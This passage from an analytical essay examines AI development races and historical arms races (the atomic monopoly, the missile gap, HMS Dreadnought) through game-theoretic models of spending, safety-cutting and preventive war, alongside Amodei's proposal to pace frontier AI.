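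President Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This objection is strongest if the race has a finish line and the rival does most of its own research, because the leader could then lose everything by slowing down. If neither is true, the leader can give up several months and stay ahead.

Some critics distrust the leader's motives more than its calculations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei wants legislation too, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because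 laws take time to pass.

Suspicion of the leader also makes the third step harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate. If American companies slowed their research and China couldn't buy the machines it needed, the result would resemble the fourth case in the first table, where the leader wins.

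Amodei thinks a broad agreement on the pace of AI is much harder to reach than a narrow one, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. Kumari reports that he thinks any agreement with China must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that breaking it would not give one side a decisive military advantage. For example, governments might start by banning certain dangerous uses and later limit how fast AI can improve itself.

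In November, Amodei (2026) outlined national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a general duty to pace development, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. An American law of this kind would not bind companies in China, so until Beijing adopted similar limits, only the leader would have to wait.

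## When an advantage starts an arms race

If a leader and a rival haven't agreed to wait, both may respond to the gap between them by spending more. This becomes an arms race only if the leader can't win before the rival's response takes effect, the rival still gains from spending more, and the leader can respond in turn.

The leader wins, and the spending stops, if it can use its lead before the rival catches up. The rival gives up if another unit of investment would cost it more than it would bring in, as in the patent races. The rival overtakes the leader if the leader runs out of money or notices the rival too late.

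### The leader's answer

In the race to 1,000 units of progress, a rival that orders 150 units of compute on the first day finishes in month 8, a month after a leader that orders none. A margin that narrow might worry the leader enough that it orders 50 units on the same day, doubling its compute from month 4. The leader then finishes in month 5.5, and the rival still finishes in month 8. Together they have paid for 200 extra units of compute, and both finish earlier as a result, but the leader would have won anyway.

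The rival could order more, but so could the leader.

| Leader's compute from month 4 | Leader finishes in month | Compute the rival needs to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 267 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 533 |
| 150 | 5 | 800 |
| 200 | 4.75 | 1,067 |

The rival always needs 5.33 times as much compute as the leader, because when the new machines arrive it has 800 units of progress left to make while the leader has 300, and each machine does half as much for the rival. A leader that responds immediately can therefore offset the rival's investment by spending less than a fifth as much. The rival can win only if it has more than five times the leader's budget or the leader stops responding.

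A rival that foresees the leader's response may still order 150 units if finishing in month 8 instead of month 20 is valuable in itself, for example because it can start selling its product a year sooner.

### Why a closer race costs more

In a contest where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, spending depends on the size of the leader's advantage. If the leader's effort counts a times as much as the rival's and both spend at the same time, each spends a/(1 + a)² of the prize's value.

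| Leader's advantage | Total spending | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of the prize | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Twofold | 44% | 67% | 44% | 11% |
| Fivefold | 28% | 83% | 69% | 3% |
| Tenfold | 17% | 91% | 83% | 1% |

Competitors spend the most in total when they are evenly matched, so a rival that catches up makes the race more expensive for both. If the rival reduces the leader's advantage from tenfold to twofold by hiring and copying, its expected profit rises by about 10 percent of the prize, which is the most it would pay for the improvement. The leader's expected profit falls by 38 percent of the prize, so the leader would pay almost four times as much to prevent the improvement as the rival would pay to make it.

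In this model, spending affects who wins and is otherwise wasted. Real research can produce something useful even for the loser, so the model's totals overstate the waste. Players in Kassab and Xie's laboratory races also tried hardest when they were level, which supports the pattern.

### Taking less care

A close race can also be more dangerous, because competitors may save time by being less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a powerful military technology. Each state has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit.

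The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that this doesn't cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two. Both get 0 in a disaster, so when η is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

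e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With an m of 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning. With an m of 10 it gives 73 percent, and with an m of 50 it gives 99 percent.

Higher decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety adds more to a state's chance of winning. In the extreme case, the state with the higher performance always wins. If both states also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 removes the risk entirely, a gap of 0.45 leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent chance.

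Learning a rival's capability can lower the risk if the two states turn out to be far apart, because both can relax, but it can raise the risk if they are close, because each then has a reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is low, the race is safer if each side knows the other's capability than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, knowing each other's capability can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, the effect reverses when the decisiveness parameter, m, is 6, which means a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

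The risk rises further if the loser also tests the technology. Each side's care then protects everyone, so each has less reason to be careful itself.

Early work on the atomic bomb fits the argument about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that spending money would produce a bomb. Secrecy and spending then both increased, and spending on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, reached 0.4 percent of national income by 1944.

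The missile race of the late 1950s shows what can happen when a country doesn't know it is ahead. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Soviet bluff was meant to discourage the United States, but it started an arms race in which the Soviet Union was at a disadvantage.

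These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. South Africa's secret nuclear programme appears among the races with a small gap, although the superpowers were far ahead of it. The rapid American build-up after 1961 also needs another explanation, because by then the United States knew it was ahead.

### Racing to ruin

Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose its level of safety only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms will stop developing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves. Both firms advance at the same speed, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on the more advanced of the two firms' technologies and disappears only when both firms have stopped.

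A firm should stop when the rate at which progress raises its profits is no higher than the rate at which disaster could strike. In one example, progress raises a firm's profits by 30 percent per period if market shares are fixed. If customers move to the better product, a firm that is level with its rival gains another 50 percent by pulling ahead. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 per period and grows at a rate of 40 percent. The chances of disaster below follow from these values.

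| Situation | Period in which development stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares are fixed | 1.0 | 22% |
| Firms compete for market share, earliest stop | 1.9 | 44% |
| Firms compete for market share, latest stop | 3.5 | 78% |

The earliest stopping point is where a firm would quit if its rival had never left the start, and the latest is where it would quit if its rival were level with it and no longer moving. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the latest point, because each knows that if it stopped, the other would too.

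When each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each would rather stop second. The firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps going, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

In an example where disaster arrives after one period on average, a joint stop is worth ten times a firm's current profit per period, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times that profit. Because the difference is so large, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average. Slow news alone is therefore a weak reason to race in this example.

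Distrust is a stronger reason to race. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With an average delay of two periods, both race forever if each thinks the chance that its rival would ever stop is below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first can be worth the risk, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

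Faster news can also make cooperation harder. If each firm puts the chance at about 8 percent, they can agree to stop at the same time as long as news takes more than 2.3 periods on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, the agreement fails because each firm would rather continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about 0.56 periods, cooperation is possible again because a firm that stops first gets a quick enough answer.

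Neither firm in this model starts with a lead or can spend more to go faster, so the model can't show whether later investment overcomes an early advantage. But it explains why two competitors that both want to stop might continue.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

In the game by Roussel and colleagues, a leader (the "frontrunner") and a rival (the "laggard") are two states developing artificial superintelligence. Each decides once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 percent risk of losing control. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1.

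If the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a great deal, their formulas give the following results.

| Frontrunner's chance if both choose the same | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both racing and both pausing are equilibria | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | never | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
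| 88% | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | never | C above 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it would probably win anyway, but makes the laggard less willing, because racing is its only realistic chance of winning. If the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning, it pauses once it believes that losing control would be at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard pauses only when it believes this ratio is at least 3.6. Between those values, the laggard can take advantage of the frontrunner's pause by continuing to race.

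A smaller prize brings the two closer together. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the laggard would join the pause at 2.2 instead of 3.6.

The 15 percent is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, and the results are sensitive to it. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and saved correspondingly less effort, two evenly matched states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 for a mutual pause to be possible. Nobody knows the value of C. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action to argue that states increasingly see the cost as high, but this evidence doesn't show how a government would weigh it against winning.

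The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The more important limitation here is that each state chooses only once. The laggard can't invest more after seeing the frontrunner pause, and the frontrunner can't resume when it notices the laggard investing more.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

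A leader that expects to lose its advantage could also use force while it is still ahead. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition under which this is tempting. In its model, two states divide something of value, such as territory. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys a share d. The rival would win a war today with probability p, and tomorrow with the higher probability p + Δ.

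If the leader attacks today, it can expect to keep (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the rival can demand tomorrow what it could then get by fighting, or (p + Δ)(1 − d), and the leader keeps the rest. When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the leader prefers to attack if

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the leader loses by letting the balance shift, and the right side is the cost of war.

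Suppose the rival would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The leader would expect to keep 56 percent of the original value by attacking. If the rival's chance is about to rise to 60 percent, waiting would leave the leader with 52 percent, so it attacks. If the rival's chance will rise only to 50 percent, waiting would leave the leader with 60 percent, so it does better by keeping the peace.

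| Share of the value that war destroys | Smallest increase in the rival's chance of winning that makes attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% or more | no increase is enough |

Both states would be better off if the rival promised not to exploit its future strength and kept that promise, because they would avoid the losses of a war. But once the rival was stronger, it would have a strong incentive to break the promise, and nobody could stop it. Powell therefore treats this as a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when the two states know everything about each other.

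He finds the same problem when a concession itself changes the balance of power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass it needs for its defence. Each such concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Giving up a technology could have the same effect.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between August 1945, when it dropped two on Japan, and 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. This was one of the largest technological leads in history, yet it gave the United States no lasting control over its rival.

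The American atomic stockpile was much smaller than outsiders assumed. According to declassified figures, it held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Teams needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and as late as 1948 only around 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

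The monopoly didn't give the United States its way in disputes short of war either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, while it still had no atomic bomb, and the Western allies had to supply the city by air.

The United States also tried to prevent the race. In June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before introducing controls. When the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted at the end of December, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.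 The plan failed because it lacked Soviet agreement.

Powell's argument about concessions helps explain the deadlock. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. To accept the other's plan, each government would have had to weaken itself first and trust the other to follow.

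The Soviet Union had run a small bomb project since 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to expand it without regard to cost. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first device was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the programme one or two years. Most of the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test went into finding uranium ore and building the plants that turned it into plutonium.

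Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government rejected the idea. Powell's condition suggests why an attack was unattractive even on purely strategic grounds. If a Soviet bomb would have raised the Soviet chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points, an attack would have made sense only if the war destroyed less than about 23 percent of what was at stake. The war would probably have begun with the loss of Western Europe, and would have destroyed far more than that. The government also thought it had more time than it did. In July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

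The conditions for an arms race were therefore in place by 1949. The United States had not been able to use its lead in time, and even a few Soviet bombs were valuable because they could deter an attack by a country with many more. The United States could also respond, and President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States tested one successfully in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a thermonuclear test in August 1953. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 weapons in 1967, and the Soviet one at roughly 40,000 in the 1980s.

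This history is weaker evidence about what a more determined leader could have done. The United States sent most of its army home after 1945 and built few bombs until 1948, so it never tried to turn the monopoly into a decisive advantage. The bomb was also better suited to destroying a country than to controlling it, which may not be true of every new technology.

### HMS Dreadnought

The naval race between Britain and Germany began when Britain, which was ahead, built a battleship that made its own fleet obsolete. In 1905, Britain had more than 40 modern battleships and Germany had about 20. That October, the Royal Navy started building HMS Dreadnought, which was ready in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them.

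Britain built HMS Dreadnought in secret and in record time. According to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), the speed signaled that Britain could build more and bigger ships than Germany, and build them faster. Ships of that size also couldn't pass through the Kiel Canal, so Germany would have to widen it, which in theory made joining the race too expensive.

The signal did not deter Germany, which began its first ship of the new type in the summer of 1907, started widening the canal the same year, and in 1908 adopted a plan for four large warships a year. One ship was a small commitment compared with what Britain would have spent on its navy anyway, and the contest model predicts that such an investment won't deter a rival.

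When the first German dreadnought entered service in October 1909, Britain already had seven, counting the faster but more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Britain had not used its three-year lead to weaken Germany. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the Dreadnought, had suggested attacking the German fleet in harbour without warning, but no government took up the idea.

Each additional ship was valuable to Germany even though its navy remained behind Britain's, because its strategy didn't require the largest fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would avoid a fight rather than lose too many ships defeating it.

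Britain responded in 1909, after reports that Germany was secretly building ships faster than planned. Winston Churchill, a minister who wanted to spend more on welfare, joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships, the economists had offered four, and "we finally compromised on eight" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2025). The German acceleration turned out to be much smaller than Britain had feared, so the leader was responding to a partly imaginary threat, as in the missile race fifty years later.

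The British naval budget rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to more than £46 million in 1913–14. When war began in August 1914, both Britain and Germany had paid for entirely new fleets, and Britain still led, with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service to Germany's 17.

By then Germany had largely given up trying to close the gap. From 1912 it gave priority to its army, which faced France and Russia, so money for another battleship had become better spent on soldiers. Britain's responses may have contributed by making each German ship less useful, but the threat on land would have drawn money away from the navy anyway.

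The naval race eased before 1914, which also makes it hard to blame for the war. More general evidence on arms races and war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite early studies that found a link between rapid arming and war, and later ones that found it only for some kinds of arms race. *Military Spending and War* uses 75 years of data and finds that raising military spending has no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduces it in the long run. But when wars happen, higher spending makes them deadlier.

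### Keeping an innovation back

Britain might have kept more of its lead by not building the Dreadnought. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore have modelled a case in which a leader gains by withholding an innovation. The leader's existing equipment is part of its advantage, and it loses that part if an innovation makes everyone's equipment obsolete.

Suppose the leader has 40 battleships and the rival has 20. If the leader introduced a new type that made all 60 worthless, and built four a year for the two years before the rival's first one was ready, its lead would shrink from 20 ships to 8. A rival that then built one more ship a year than the leader would catch up in 8 years instead of 20.

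The leader should therefore release the innovation if it can win during the two years when it alone has the new ships. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the rival would introduce the ship first if the leader withheld it. Suppose the rival would do so with probability q and gain a lead of eight ships. Withholding then gives the leader an expected lead of 20(1 − q) − 8q ships, compared with eight if it goes first, so withholding is better if q is below about 43 percent.

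The leader can improve these odds by finishing the design and keeping it ready. If it could respond quickly enough to limit the rival's head start to two ships, withholding would be better as long as the probability was below about 55 percent.

Britain had followed a policy like this for much of the nineteenth century. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship, Gloire, in November 1859. Britain, which had larger shipyards, launched the bigger and faster Warrior 13 months later and soon had more armoured ships than France.

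Waiting looked much riskier in 1905. That spring, the United States Congress authorised two battleships armed only with large guns, and Japan started building one that it intended to arm the same way. With two other navies pursuing the same idea, the chance that somebody else would make the British fleet obsolete was probably well above 55 percent, so Fisher had little to gain by holding the ship back.
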